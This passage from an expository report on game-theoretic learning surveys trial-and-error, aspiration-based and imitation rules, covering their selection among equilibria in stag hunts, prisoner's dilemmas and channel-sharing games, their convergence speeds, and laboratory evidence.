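Peyton Young proposed the first of these rules, trial-and-error learning, in 2009. Pradelski and Young (2010) keep its structure in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* and illustrate it with a commuter. A content commuter takes the usual route, occasionally tries another, and may switch if it is faster. If the usual route gets slower for several days, the commuter becomes discontent and takes a random route every day until one seems good enough.

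| Mood | Action | What ends the mood |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The benchmark, with an experiment now and then | A payoff that changes without an experiment: watchful if it fell, hopeful if it rose |
| Watchful | The benchmark | A second low payoff (discontent) or a return to normal (content) |
| Hopeful | The benchmark | A second high payoff (content, with a higher benchmark) or a return to normal (content) |
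| Discontent | Random every round | The player settles on the action it has just tried |

A watchful player whose payoff jumps above the benchmark becomes hopeful, and a hopeful player whose payoff drops below it becomes watchful.

In Young's version, content players always adopt an experiment that raises their payoff. According to *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, the players then spend nearly all their time at pure Nash equilibria if the game has one, experiments are rare enough and the players' payoffs are interdependent, a condition explained below. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the rule selects.

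Pradelski and Young make both kinds of acceptance random. A content player experiments with probability ε. If the experiment raises its payoff by g, it adopts the new action with probability ε^G(g). A discontent player that receives payoff u from an action settles on it with probability ε^F(u). F and G are decreasing linear functions, so players are more likely to accept larger gains and payoffs. With n players, F must stay between 0 and 1/(2n), and G between 0 and 1/2. Under these conditions, the players spend nearly all their time at the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

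A completely uncoupled rule with finite memory can guarantee at most that players spend nearly all their time at a Nash equilibrium. Pradelski and Young cite Yakov Babichenko's proof that no such rule can make play converge to one in general games.

### One cycle in the stag hunt

The running example uses F(u) = 0.24 − 0.04u, G(g) = 0.5 − 0.1g and ε = 0.01. With these values, a discontent player accepts a payoff of 5 with probability 83%, 4 with 69%, 3 with 58% and 1 with 40%. The table shows what happens to two players who start content at (B,B).

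| Round | Play | Payoffs | Player 1 afterwards | Player 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B (player 1 experiments) | 1, 3 | Content, keeps B | Watchful |
| 2 | A, B (player 1 experiments again) | 1, 3 | Content, keeps B | Discontent |
| 3 | B, A | 3, 1 | Watchful | Discontent |
| 4 | B, A | 3, 1 | Discontent | Discontent |
| 5 | A, B | 1, 3 | Discontent | Discontent |
| 6 | A, A | 5, 5 | Content with A and 5 | Content with A and 5 |

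A single experiment at (B,B) does not move play away from it, because the watchful partner waits a round and sees its payoff return to 4. Leaving (B,B) takes two experiments, most often by the same player twice in a row, which happens about once in 5,000 rounds. Leaving (A,A) also takes two. A mismatch can end after one, because the lone stag hunter's payoff rises from 1 to 4 if it tries B, and it may keep B at once.

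The two equilibria are equally hard to leave, so they differ in how easily discontent players settle there. If both players have just tried A, they both settle with probability ε^0.04 × ε^0.04 = ε^0.08. If both have just tried B, the probability is ε^0.16. Risk dominance does not affect this comparison.

The preference for (A,A) is weak, however. As ε shrinks, the time spent at (A,A) relative to (B,B) grows only in proportion to ε^(−0.08). If experiments become a million times rarer, that ratio roughly triples, and each stay at an equilibrium lasts about a trillion times longer. Even the steepest F that the conditions allow would raise the ratio less than sixfold with the same change. Pradelski and Young don't claim that their conditions are the loosest possible.

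Pradelski and Young's rule also works in larger groups. Chasparis's automaton with a threshold led three hunters to hunt hare, because reaching the equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag required two of them in turn to settle for a payoff of 1. Suppose the three use Pradelski and Young's rule instead, and each hare hunter loses half a unit for every hunter who goes after the stag. One hunter who tries stag twice in a row then makes both partners discontent, and all three start searching together. The theorem implies that the rule selects the equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag, and nobody has to settle for 1 along the way.

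### When one player can't affect another

The half unit matters because all these theorems require interdependence, which means that any group of players that leaves someone out can change the payoff of at least one outsider, whatever everyone is currently doing. Pradelski and Young point out that a game with no tied payoffs always satisfies this. Road traffic does too, since any driver can move onto a route that someone else is using.

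The safe-B variant fails the test, because a hare hunter gets 4 whatever the partner does. Two failed experiments by one player at (B,B) therefore leave the other content, and the search never begins. To leave (B,B), both players must experiment at the same time, and at least one must then adopt A. At (A,A), trying B twice in a row still makes the partner discontent, and the partner may then settle on B for good. With the same F and G, the rule selects (B,B) in this variant.

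Some interdependent games have no pure equilibrium. In these games, Pradelski and Young's rule selects the outcome with the highest score, which is a weighted difference between the total payoff and the largest gain any one player could make by switching. In one of their examples, the outcome that gives each player 30 has the highest total, but one player could gain 10 by switching. Another outcome gives the players 24 and 23, and neither could gain more than 6 by switching. The rule selects the first outcome unless the gain from switching has more than 3.25 times the weight of the total.

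### The highest total, equilibrium or not

*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) drops the watchful and hopeful moods. Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1. A content player experiments with probability ε^c, where c is larger than the number of players. Whenever its action or payoff differs from the benchmark, even for the better, it accepts the new payoff u with probability ε^(1−u) and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent player chooses an action at random and becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the payoff it receives.

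Without a watchful mood, one experiment can upset any settled outcome, so an equilibrium no longer has extra protection. All settled outcomes are equally hard to leave. They differ only in how easily a discontent group settles on them, and for n players with total payoff W that probability is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon^{1-u_i}=\varepsilon^{\,n-W}$$

The group is therefore most likely to settle on the outcome with the highest total payoff. Dividing the prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 10 brings them into the required range. The totals are then 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.5 for a lone defection and 0.4 for mutual defection, so the rule selects mutual cooperation.

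| Rule | What it selects | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Some pure equilibrium | Either equilibrium | (D,D) |
| Pradelski and Young | The pure equilibrium with the highest total | (A,A) | (D,D) |
| Marden and colleagues | The outcome with the highest total | (A,A) | (C,C) |

Adding payoffs across players assumes that one player's unit is worth the same as another's. If a designer multiplies one turbine's payoffs by ten, the group will favour that turbine.

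Shah and Marden show that a selfish player can exploit a rule that finds the highest total payoff by following it but feeding it distorted payoffs. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma records 4 as 0.9 and records 1, 2 and 3 as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, while the partner records 1 as 0.1 and 3 as 0.3. The recorded total is then 1.0 when the distorter defects alone and only 0.33 when both cooperate, so the rule leads the pair to the outcome where the distorter gets 4 and the partner gets 1. The partner can't detect the distortion. Shah and Marden prove that every completely uncoupled rule that reliably finds the highest total can be exploited in some game.

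A faulty player can do as much damage as a selfish one. If one player always cooperates, the other learns to defect, and if one chooses at random, the other never settles because its payoff keeps changing. Shah and Marden show that no completely uncoupled rule copes with such players in every game, and they suggest that robustness may require some communication.

### How long the group has to wait

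Requiring c to exceed the number of players makes large groups very slow. A group of n discontent players may need about ε^(−n) attempts to settle on a poor outcome. If players experimented more often than that, the group could spend much of its time discontent. The table shows roughly how many rounds pass between experiments in a settled group when c is about n.

| Players | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
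|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 2 billion |
| 10 | 1 billion | 10^19 |

A larger ε shortens the wait but makes the group favor outcomes with higher totals less strongly. If one outcome's total is 0.1 higher than another's, the group is 1.26 times as likely to settle on it with ε = 0.1, and 1.58 times as likely with ε = 0.01. Making it ten times as likely requires an ε of one in ten billion, and even two players would then experiment only about once in 5 × 10^19 rounds.

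Pradelski and Young's rule avoids the first problem, since two experiments can upset an equilibrium in a group of any size. But the cap on F falls as the group grows. With ten players and payoffs between 0 and 1, an extra 0.1 in total payoff makes a difference of at most 7% when ε is one in a million.

In *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025) tested Marden and colleagues' rule on a game with ten players, two actions each and random payoffs. They ran it for 10^10 rounds and searched for the best ε between 0.00001 and 0.5. The players spent a negligible share of the time at the best of the 1,024 outcomes, and their total payoff averaged about 11% below the maximum.

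### One bit of communication

Their alternative lets each player broadcast one bit per round. For a fixed number of rounds, everyone plays at random. A player whose payoff u is above a fixed threshold sends 1 with probability ε^(1−u), and otherwise it sends 0. When everyone sends 1, each player adds one to its count for the action it has just taken, and after the last round it commits to the action with the highest count. The probability that everyone sends 1 is ε^(n−W), as in Marden and colleagues' rule. But here the players learn at once when all of them are satisfied, so they can count such rounds instead of settling on an action and waiting for a rare experiment to make them change it.

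Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best outcome grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as long as ε is below a limit that depends on the payoffs. If the stag hunt's payoffs are divided by 10, ε must be below about one in 1,000, and both players send 1 at (A,A) less than once in 4,000 rounds. If the payoffs are divided by just over 5, ε can be as large as 1/32, and both players send 1 at (A,A) in about one round in four. For ten players, 1,024 outcomes and a lead of 0.1 for the best one, ε must be below 10^(−30). This condition is sufficient but may be much stricter than necessary, since their ten-player simulations found the best outcome.

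Knowing the top payoff also speeds up learning without communication. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) changes the four-mood rule so that a content player who already gets the maximum payoff of 1 never experiments. If some outcome gives everyone 1, the group reaches it with probability 1 and never leaves. In the stag hunt with payoffs divided by 5, that outcome is (A,A). Experiments no longer need to be rare, because they can't move the pair away from (A,A). With ε = 0.1, one of two players at (B,B) experiments twice in a row about once in 50 rounds. However, the designer has to know that nothing pays more than 5, much as with a fixed threshold between 4 and 5.

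The one-bit rule requires every player to hear from all the others. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026), players communicate only with neighbours, over links that sometimes fail. Each player passes on a table of who was content in recent rounds and takes a majority vote over the versions it has collected. Players also keep each action for a number of rounds, sometimes trying the others, to learn whether it is close to a best reply. This lets them look for the best equilibrium instead of the best outcome overall, again with a logarithmic guarantee.

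### Holding a plan for many rounds

Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko had already used long commitments in a rule for two players who don't communicate. As Chasparis and colleagues describe it, each player commits to a series of actions for a block of k rounds, then compares the block's average payoff with its aspiration level, which is its average payoff over all earlier blocks. It keeps the series if the block's payoff was high enough. If k is large enough, the players' payoffs end up close to the Pareto-efficient ones with probability 1.

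In the stag hunt, only (A,A) is efficient, so both players end up earning nearly 5. In the prisoner's dilemma, the efficient average payoffs are the points on the two lines that join (3,3) to (4,1) and to (1,4). The result doesn't determine where on those lines the players end up, so the outcome can be efficient but unfair.

### Sharing a channel

Chasparis and colleagues study fairness in common-pool games, where several players compete for one resource. In their example, the resource is a radio channel. Each player chooses a transmission power and gets through only if that power is strictly higher than everyone else's, so nobody gets through if there is a tie for the highest. For the same outcome, higher power gives a lower payoff. The table gives the payoffs for the version they simulated, which has two players and four power levels.

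| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | −0.1, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.7 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.6, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.6 | −0.3, −0.3 |

Under the aspiration rule with trembles, ties become rare because every outcome without a tie gives both players a higher payoff than any tie. Stag hunters end up at (A,A) for the same reason. Chasparis and colleagues prove that if trembles are rare and aspirations adjust slowly, each of n players succeeds 1/n of the time in the long run. In their two-player simulation, each player's share of successes approached one half.

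The equal shares come from symmetry. Swapping the players' roles turns every path from one outcome to another into an equally likely path between the swapped outcomes, so the group spends as much time where player 1 succeeds as where player 2 does. This argument doesn't depend on aspirations, so it would also apply to Marden and colleagues' rule if all the players used the same settings. It would fail for any rule if one player's costs were higher.

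The players' shares are equal only in the long run. By a rough calculation, at the simulated settings the same player gets through in every round for more than a thousand rounds before either player changes its power. The conflict in the table is also mild, because a player who fails to get through receives at most 0.1 less than the one who succeeds. The theorem requires this difference to be smaller than the gap between the worst payoff without a tie and the best payoff with one, which is 0.6 here. It would not cover a channel where the loser gets almost nothing.

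Other rules favour fair outcomes. Kiremitci and Sayin's players can maximise the product of payoffs instead of the sum. In Napel's bargaining game, both splits add up to 4, but the product is 4 for the equal split and 3 for the unequal one. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) analyses a rule whose stochastically stable states are approximate equilibria that maximise the payoff of the worst-off player. The equal split is also better by that standard, because its worst-off player gets 2 rather than 1.

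## Large populations with changing partners

The groups in the last section kept the same members from round to round. Now suppose 1,000 stag hunters pair off at random every round and all expect 5. One tries B and gets 3, and the partner gets 1. In a fixed pair, the partner would start searching, which would affect the first player's payoffs. Here the two have a one in 999 chance of meeting again in the next round, so the partner's search will almost certainly affect other players instead.

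Changing partners removes the main obstacle to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4 round after round, because the cooperators it has disappointed are playing with someone else. In the stag hunt, changing partners also removes the usual way out of (B,B), which is for both partners to search at once. A disappointed player who tries A in a population of hare hunters almost certainly meets another hare hunter and gets 1.

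### Counting mistakes

Two 1993 papers, one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and the other by Peyton Young, set the benchmark for large populations. In the long run, populations of belief learners who occasionally make mistakes usually settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) describes this as the standard result.

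In the stag hunt, A is the better reply only if more than 60% of the population plays it. If all 100 members of a population play B, about 60 of them have to switch to A by mistake before the others have a reason to follow. If all 100 play A, about 40 mistakes are enough to make B the better reply. If each mistake has probability ε, the switch from all-B to all-A has probability of order ε^60, and the reverse switch has probability of order ε^40. As ε shrinks, the population spends nearly all its time at all-B.

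Mohammadi and colleagues also analyse players who are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff it loses them. The first hare hunter to try A gives up 3, and the loss falls steadily to zero as the share of stag hunters rises to 60%. These losses add up to a barrier of 0.9 per member of the population. When stag hunters switch to B, the loss starts at 2 and reaches zero after 40% have switched, which gives a barrier of only 0.4. Both ways of modelling mistakes therefore favour B.

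A large population takes a very long time to cross either barrier. If each of 100 players errs in one round out of ten, 40 or more err in the same round about once in 300 trillion rounds. Over any realistic period, the population stays at whichever equilibrium it reached first.

### Players who like or dislike risk

The 60% tipping point assumes that players care only about average payoffs. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the average with the entropic risk measure, which values an uncertain payoff R at

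$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

A positive β describes a player who likes risk and gives extra weight to high payoffs, while a negative β gives extra weight to low payoffs. At β = 0 the measure is the ordinary average. The table shows how players with different attitudes to risk value the two actions when the partner is equally likely to play either.

| β | Value of A (5 or 1) | Value of B (3 or 4) | Share of A needed to make A the better choice |
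|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.68 | 3.38 | 89% |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 60% |
| 0.28 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.33 | 3.62 | 29% |

Once the tipping point falls below 50%, leaving all-A takes more mistakes than leaving all-B, and the population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In the running example, this happens at a β of about 0.28, or about 0.42 if mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer.

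Mohammadi and colleagues find that, in general, players who like risk enough reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and players who dislike it enough reach the maximin equilibrium, in which both choose their maximin actions. In the stag hunt, the maximin equilibrium is (B,B). When one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, attitudes to risk do not affect which equilibrium is selected. The benchmark therefore applies to risk-neutral players, and a fairly mild taste for risk overturns it in the stag hunt.

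A threshold between 4 and 5 resembles an extreme taste for risk. A player who cares only about the chance of a satisfactory payoff will choose A even if only one partner in a hundred hunts stag, because B never gives one. But satisficing players do not know these chances, and their choices depend on how closely they follow their payoffs.

### Switching almost at random

Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, study a population in which every player has the same fixed aspiration level ρ. In each round one player, chosen at random, looks at its average payoff u against the rest of the population and switches to the other action with probability

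$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\omega(\rho-u)}}$$

The parameter ω sets how strongly payoffs influence switching. If it is zero, the player switches half the time, whatever the payoff. If it is very large, the player always switches when disappointed and never when satisfied. Du and colleagues obtain their main result for values close to zero, which they call weak selection. With ω = 0.1 and an aspiration level of 4.5, a player with a payoff of 5 switches 49% of the time, and one with a payoff of 1 switches 59% of the time.

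In two-player games, they find that A is more common than B in the long run if A's row of the payoff table has the higher sum. This condition does not include the aspiration level. In the stag hunt, A's row adds up to 5 + 1 = 6 and B's to 3 + 4 = 7, so B is more common.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues give an intuitive explanation in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (2021). When payoffs barely influence switching, everyone plays A about half the time. A player therefore earns about half a unit more on average from B and is a little more satisfied with it. Raising the aspiration level by 1 increases the player's chance of dropping each action by nearly the same amount, so it favors neither.

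Risk dominance is defined by comparing row sums, so in this setting aspirations select the risk-dominant action. But the selection is much weaker than in the earlier sections. In the stag hunt, the long-run share of A is about 1/2 − ω/16, so with ω = 0.1 the shares are 49.4% for A and 50.6% for B. The population never settles at either equilibrium.

Zhou and colleagues show that the condition holds when players interact only with neighbours on a network, however uneven, and when each player has its own aspiration level and way of responding to a shortfall. In their simulations, 1,000 players on three kinds of network switched from favouring one action to favouring the other at the payoff the condition predicts.

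The condition does change if a player's aspiration level depends on its current action. Under the same approximation, hunting stag is more common in the stag hunt if players' aspiration level is at least half a unit higher when they hunt hare than when they hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is more common if their aspiration level is more than 1 unit higher when they defect than when they cooperate.

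### The same rule in a pair and in a crowd

Zhou and colleagues' theorem covers any population of two or more, so two players who always meet each other also slightly favour B if they switch almost at random. Changing partners therefore cannot be the whole reason why the result differs from those of Karandikar and colleagues, whose players always keep a satisfactory action. Part of the reason is how strongly payoffs influence switching.

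Setting ω to 5 makes the players in Du and colleagues' model much more decisive. With an aspiration level of 4.5, a player who gets 5 now switches 8% of the time, and one who gets 3 nearly always switches. The table shows the results of their formulas for a fixed pair and for a large population.

| Aspiration level | Fixed pair: share of time at (A,A) | Large population: share playing A |
|---|---|---|
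| 1.5 | 8% | Almost none if it starts below 62%, otherwise almost all |
| 3.5 | 99% | About 11% if it starts below 65%, otherwise almost all |
| 4.5 | 81% | About 50%, wherever it starts |

The last row shows the effect of population size most clearly. Two players who search at random soon reach (A,A). In a large population, each player's payoff depends on what all the others are trying, and a stag hunter averages 4.5 only when seven eighths of the others hunt stag too. A high threshold keeps the players searching, but the chance that 88 or more out of 100 happen to choose A at the same time is about one in 10^15.

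Du and colleagues report that their condition also predicts the more common action at higher values of ω in the three games they simulated. In one game, ten players produce a shared benefit only if enough of them contribute. With a population of 200 and a minimum of seven contributors, contributors made up 56% of the population at ω = 1 and 76% at ω = 5. According to *Individualised aspiration dynamics*, however, the criterion can differ under strong influence. The stag hunt is an example, since decisive pairs with a threshold of 4.5 mostly play (A,A) although B has the higher row sum.

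In groups of three or more, aspirations and imitation can favour different actions. In the earlier three-hunter game, each player gets 4 for hunting hare and 1 for hunting stag unless all three hunt stag. According to Du and colleagues' formulas, when payoffs have only a weak influence, sometimes copying others who earn more favours stag if the joint catch pays each hunter more than 10, while aspirations favour stag only if it pays more than 13. Imitation gives equal weight to meeting zero, one or two other stag hunters. With aspirations, players search independently and meet exactly one half the time and two only a quarter of the time, so the joint catch counts for less.

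### Keeping up with the average

In Du and colleagues' model the threshold is fixed. In Vega-Redondo and Palomino's (1999) *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, players meet new partners every period and share one threshold, their aspiration level, which follows a summary of the population's payoffs, such as the average. Dissatisfied players switch actions at a rate that increases with how far their payoffs fall below it. The population settles down in the long run, and if players are responsive enough, a constant share of them, always below half, cooperates.

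The prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report shows where the limit comes from. If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 2 + x.

| Player | Payoff | Shortfall from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator who met a cooperator | 3 | None |
| Cooperator who met a defector | 1 | 1 + x |
| Defector who met a cooperator | 4 | None |
| Defector who met a defector | 2 | x |

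Let f(s) be the rate at which players with a shortfall of s switch. The share of cooperators holds steady when equal numbers switch each way:

$$x(1-x)\,f(1+x) = (1-x)^2 f(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{f(x)}{f(1+x)}$$

An exploited cooperator always has a larger shortfall than a defector who met another defector, so the right-hand side is below 1 and x is below one half. If the rate is 1 − e^(−2s), about 35% of the population cooperates. If the rate is proportional to the shortfall, the equation has no solution above zero and cooperation dies out. "Responsive enough" therefore means that a defector is quite likely to switch even when the shortfall is small.

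Some cooperation survives because mutual defectors compare themselves with people who are doing better elsewhere. But nothing punishes a defector who meets a cooperator, so the population cannot reach the efficient outcome, although Karandikar and colleagues' fixed pairs can.

The stag hunt does no better under this rule. With the same switching rate and a threshold that tracks the average payoff, the population ends at all-B unless at least about 87% start out playing A, compared with 60% under best replies. After a mismatch both players are usually below average, but the A player earns 2 less than the B player and is quicker to switch. Until A is very common, two B players who meet earn more than the average and do not search.

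### Comparing payoffs with one other player

Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, shows that the outcome can depend on whom players compare themselves with. Here too, players meet new partners every round. A player switches if its last payoff was lower than one other player's, and the model's two versions differ in who that other player is.

In the first version, a player compares its last payoff with that of the partner it is about to meet, and switches actions if its own was lower. If a player who got 2 from mutual defection meets one who got 3 from mutual cooperation, the first switches to C and both cooperate. When two mutual defectors meet, neither switches and they defect again. If 10% of the population has just played mutual defection and everyone else has cooperated, only about 1% will play mutual defection in the next round. Posch proves that in every symmetric game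 with two players and two actions, the population ends up with the highest payoff that both players can get at once, so in the stag hunt everyone plays A.

In the second version, each player compares their payoff with that of a random member of the population and then plays with someone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone ends up defecting. In the stag hunt, equal numbers of players switch from A to B and from B to A, so a population that starts with 30% stag hunters stays at 30%.

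The first rule works because the player who switches usually adopts the action of a partner who has just done better. This restores some of the connection that changing partners had broken, although the two may never meet again. The rule requires more information than the learners in earlier sections had, since each player has to see its partner's last payoff. Posch also added players who always defect, and some cooperation survived as long as these players made up less than half the population. With more than two actions, switching at random no longer leads everyone to the same action, but copying a partner who did better still does.

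### Firms that must earn the average profit

Partners can also stay fixed while the threshold comes from the whole population. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy with a very large number of markets, each with its own fixed pair of firms. A firm keeps its strategy if it earns at least the average profit across the economy and tries another if it earns less. A firm earning below the average would not survive for long without changing, because it might go bankrupt or shareholders might replace its managers.

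Dixon proves that if some markets ever reach the best outcome in which both firms earn the same profit, the share of markets at that outcome tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no outcome with unequal profits gives the two firms a higher total, that in the long run firms expect at least the average profit but no more than the profit at that best outcome, and that a firm trying something new has some minimum chance of picking each strategy.

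Applied to the stag hunt, the process works quickly. Suppose everyone starts by choosing at random and dissatisfied players keep doing so.

| Round | Pairs at (A,A) | Pairs at (B,B) | Mismatched pairs | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 3.25 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 3.88 |
| 3 | 43.8% | 43.8% | 12.5% | 4.19 |
| 4 | 57.8% | 14.1% | 28.1% | 4.02 |
| 5 | 68.4% | 10.5% | 21.1% | 4.26 |

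Pairs at (A,A) always earn at least the average and never leave. Pairs at (B,B) earn more than the average at first and stay. By round 3 the average has passed 4, so the pairs at (B,B) start to search. From then on, a quarter of the pairs not yet at (A,A) reach it each round.

The safe-B variant gives the same result. Two hare hunters in that game cannot disappoint each other, but in Dixon's economy they are disappointed when other pairs do better. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs that defect earn 2, which is below average as soon as any pair does something else, so all pairs end up cooperating.

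Dixon also simulated firms that choose how much to produce, with 21 possible levels of output and no costs. Two firms that split the monopoly output earn 0.125 each, and two that play the ordinary competitive equilibrium earn 0.111. Early on, more markets were at the competitive equilibrium than at the collusive one, because 0.111 was still above the average profit. After about 50 rounds the average had passed 0.111, and it eventually converged to 0.125. The rise was uneven because each time the average overtook the profit at some common outcome, the firms there started experimenting and profits dropped sharply for a while.

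The result depends on how firms experiment. If firms that try something new always choose the best reply to their rival, no defector in the prisoner's dilemma ever starts to cooperate, and markets that don't already cooperate end at mutual defection. Dixon shows that even a tiny amount of randomness restores the result.

The assumption about lopsided outcomes is harder to do without. In one of Dixon's examples, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing, an average of 3. In the long run, half the markets are lopsided, three eighths are at mutual defection and one eighth are at mutual cooperation, so the average profit is 2.125. Even firms in mutual cooperation earn less than that, so they keep experimenting too and no market ever settles.

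### Unequal players

A common standard can undermine cooperation when some players always earn less. In another of Dixon's examples, one firm in each market is less efficient and earns ε less than its rival would in the same position. If every pair cooperates, the inefficient firms earn less than the average and start to experiment, so cooperation breaks down. Dixon therefore lets inefficient firms aim a little below the average. When ε and this allowance are both 0.5, most starting points again lead to full cooperation. But the allowance also lets a firm accept mutual defection when the average is low, so some economies remain at mutual defection.

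Players who judge payoffs against their own thresholds don't need to compare payoffs with one another. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2024), in *Cooperation among unequal players with aspiration-driven learning*, study whether players with different endowments and productivity learn to reciprocate one another's cooperation. Earlier studies mostly used learning rules driven by payoff comparisons, which require players to know one another's strategies, and even a complete record of past moves may not reveal those strategies. Chen and colleagues' players instead use only their own information to look for strategies that satisfy their aspirations. Over a wide range of inequality, they cooperate more than players who use the payoff-driven rules. High aspirations help cooperation when the more productive players also have the larger endowments.

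## What people do in experiments

Experiments record people's choices and earnings, but not what they would have counted as satisfactory. To find out whether people use a threshold, researchers have to look for situations where the learning rules predict different choices. Such situations are rare, partly because people, unlike the learners in the theory, may know the payoffs, watch one another, expect to meet again or care what their partner earns.

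### Gains, losses and the speed of learning

The best-known evidence for payoff reinforcement is Erev and Roth's study of twelve published games, where their models typically missed the observed choice frequencies by eight to ten percentage points. Erev and colleagues explain that each of those games has a single equilibrium, in which the players choose at random, and that the experimental conditions ruled out reciprocation. A good fit to such games is therefore little evidence about which of two equilibria people would reach. Sarin and Vahid (1999) apply a different rule to the same experiments. Under their rule, players estimate what each action will pay and choose the action with the highest estimate. They report that this rule had earlier predicted play in repeated coordination games better than reinforcement models did.

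Adding a constant to every payoff is a sharper test because it does not change the equilibria. Bereby-Meyer and Erev had people play 500 rounds of the guessing game described earlier, in which one of two events happens 70% of the time. Erev and colleagues later added two more extreme conditions. In every condition, a right guess paid 4 points more than a wrong one.

| Wrong guess | Right guess | How often people chose the likelier event |
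|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | More often |
| −2 | 2 | More often |
| 0 | 4 | Less often |
| 2 | 6 | Less often |
| −6 | −2 | Less often |

People learned faster only when a wrong guess lost points and a right one didn't. They seem to have treated zero as the line between good and bad outcomes, and they learned faster when the two guesses fell below it at different rates. The results are hard to reconcile with an aspiration level that moves with past payoffs, whether quickly or slowly. One that adjusted quickly would have removed the differences between conditions, since it would soon have been between the two payoffs in every condition. One that started at zero and adjusted slowly would have produced a large gap between the last two rows, but the 28 students who played those conditions showed no significant difference.

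Erev and colleagues also tested whether people set their reference point by the range of payoffs they see. They mixed in 50 rounds that paid zero whatever the player did. This had no effect, including when players knew only that they were choosing between two keys.

In the rule that best fitted the guessing tasks, players compare average payoffs but also consider a strategy of picking whichever option has led to losses less often. Its predictions missed the observed frequencies by about 3.5 points. When Erev and colleagues used the same settings to predict the twelve games, a rule with a reference point that adjusts faster after surprising payoffs did slightly better, with an error of 8.4 points against 9.7.

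The effect is weaker when the outcome depends on another person. Erev and colleagues had 56 students play a 500-round game in pairs, in which one player's win was the other's loss. Players didn't know the odds. They chose the option with the better record 68% of the time when they could win or lose half a point, and 63% when they could win one point or nothing. The difference is barely statistically significant. Losses may also hold people's attention, which would speed up learning even without a satisfaction threshold.

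An experiment could test whether the threshold at zero carries over to coordination games by subtracting 4.5 from every payoff in the running example. (A,A) would then be the only outcome in which anyone gains, so people with that threshold should choose stag more often.

### Stag hunts with changing partners

The fullest evidence on stag hunts comes from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), which combines data from eight earlier experiments, covering 970 people in 90 sessions in total. Participants could not communicate before playing, and their partners changed during the session. The table groups the games by their tipping point for stag, which is 60% in the running example.

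| Tipping point | People | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 | Range across games in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 106 | 91% | 96% | 96–100% |
| 50% | 90 | 69% | 90% | 90% |
| 67–69% | 100 | 75% | 57% | 53–90% |
| 75% | 170 | 56% | 41% | 0–56% |
| 80% | 464 | 65% | 49% | 13–71% |
| 88% | 40 | 52% | 0% | 0% |

With experience, people moved in the direction that both payoff reinforcement and belief learning predict, towards stag where the tipping point is low and away from it where it is high. But choices already differed between games in round 1, when nobody had earned anything. A reinforcement learner with equal starting propensities would choose stag half the time in round 1 of every game, so people evidently looked at the payoffs and formed some idea of what a partner would do.

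Risk dominance alone predicts the results poorly. Nearly everyone chose stag when stag was risk-dominant, but many people also chose it when hare was. The safe-B variant, with a tipping point of 75%, has the same structure as a game in three of the experiments. In that game, 60% of 110 people chose stag in round 1 and 56% in round 8. Sessions varied widely, and by round 8 everyone chose stag in at least one session and nobody did in at least one other. A tipping point would produce this pattern if chance put different sessions on different sides of it.

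Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, tried to separate the tipping point from the loss from a wrong choice. Their three games share a tipping point of 80% but differ in how much a player loses by hunting stag alone, compared with the gain from moving both players to the better equilibrium. The figures come from Dal Bó and colleagues' data, and the last row also includes a later experiment with an equivalent game.

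| Loss from leaving the hare equilibrium alone, as a multiple of the gain | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.36 | 75% | 71% |

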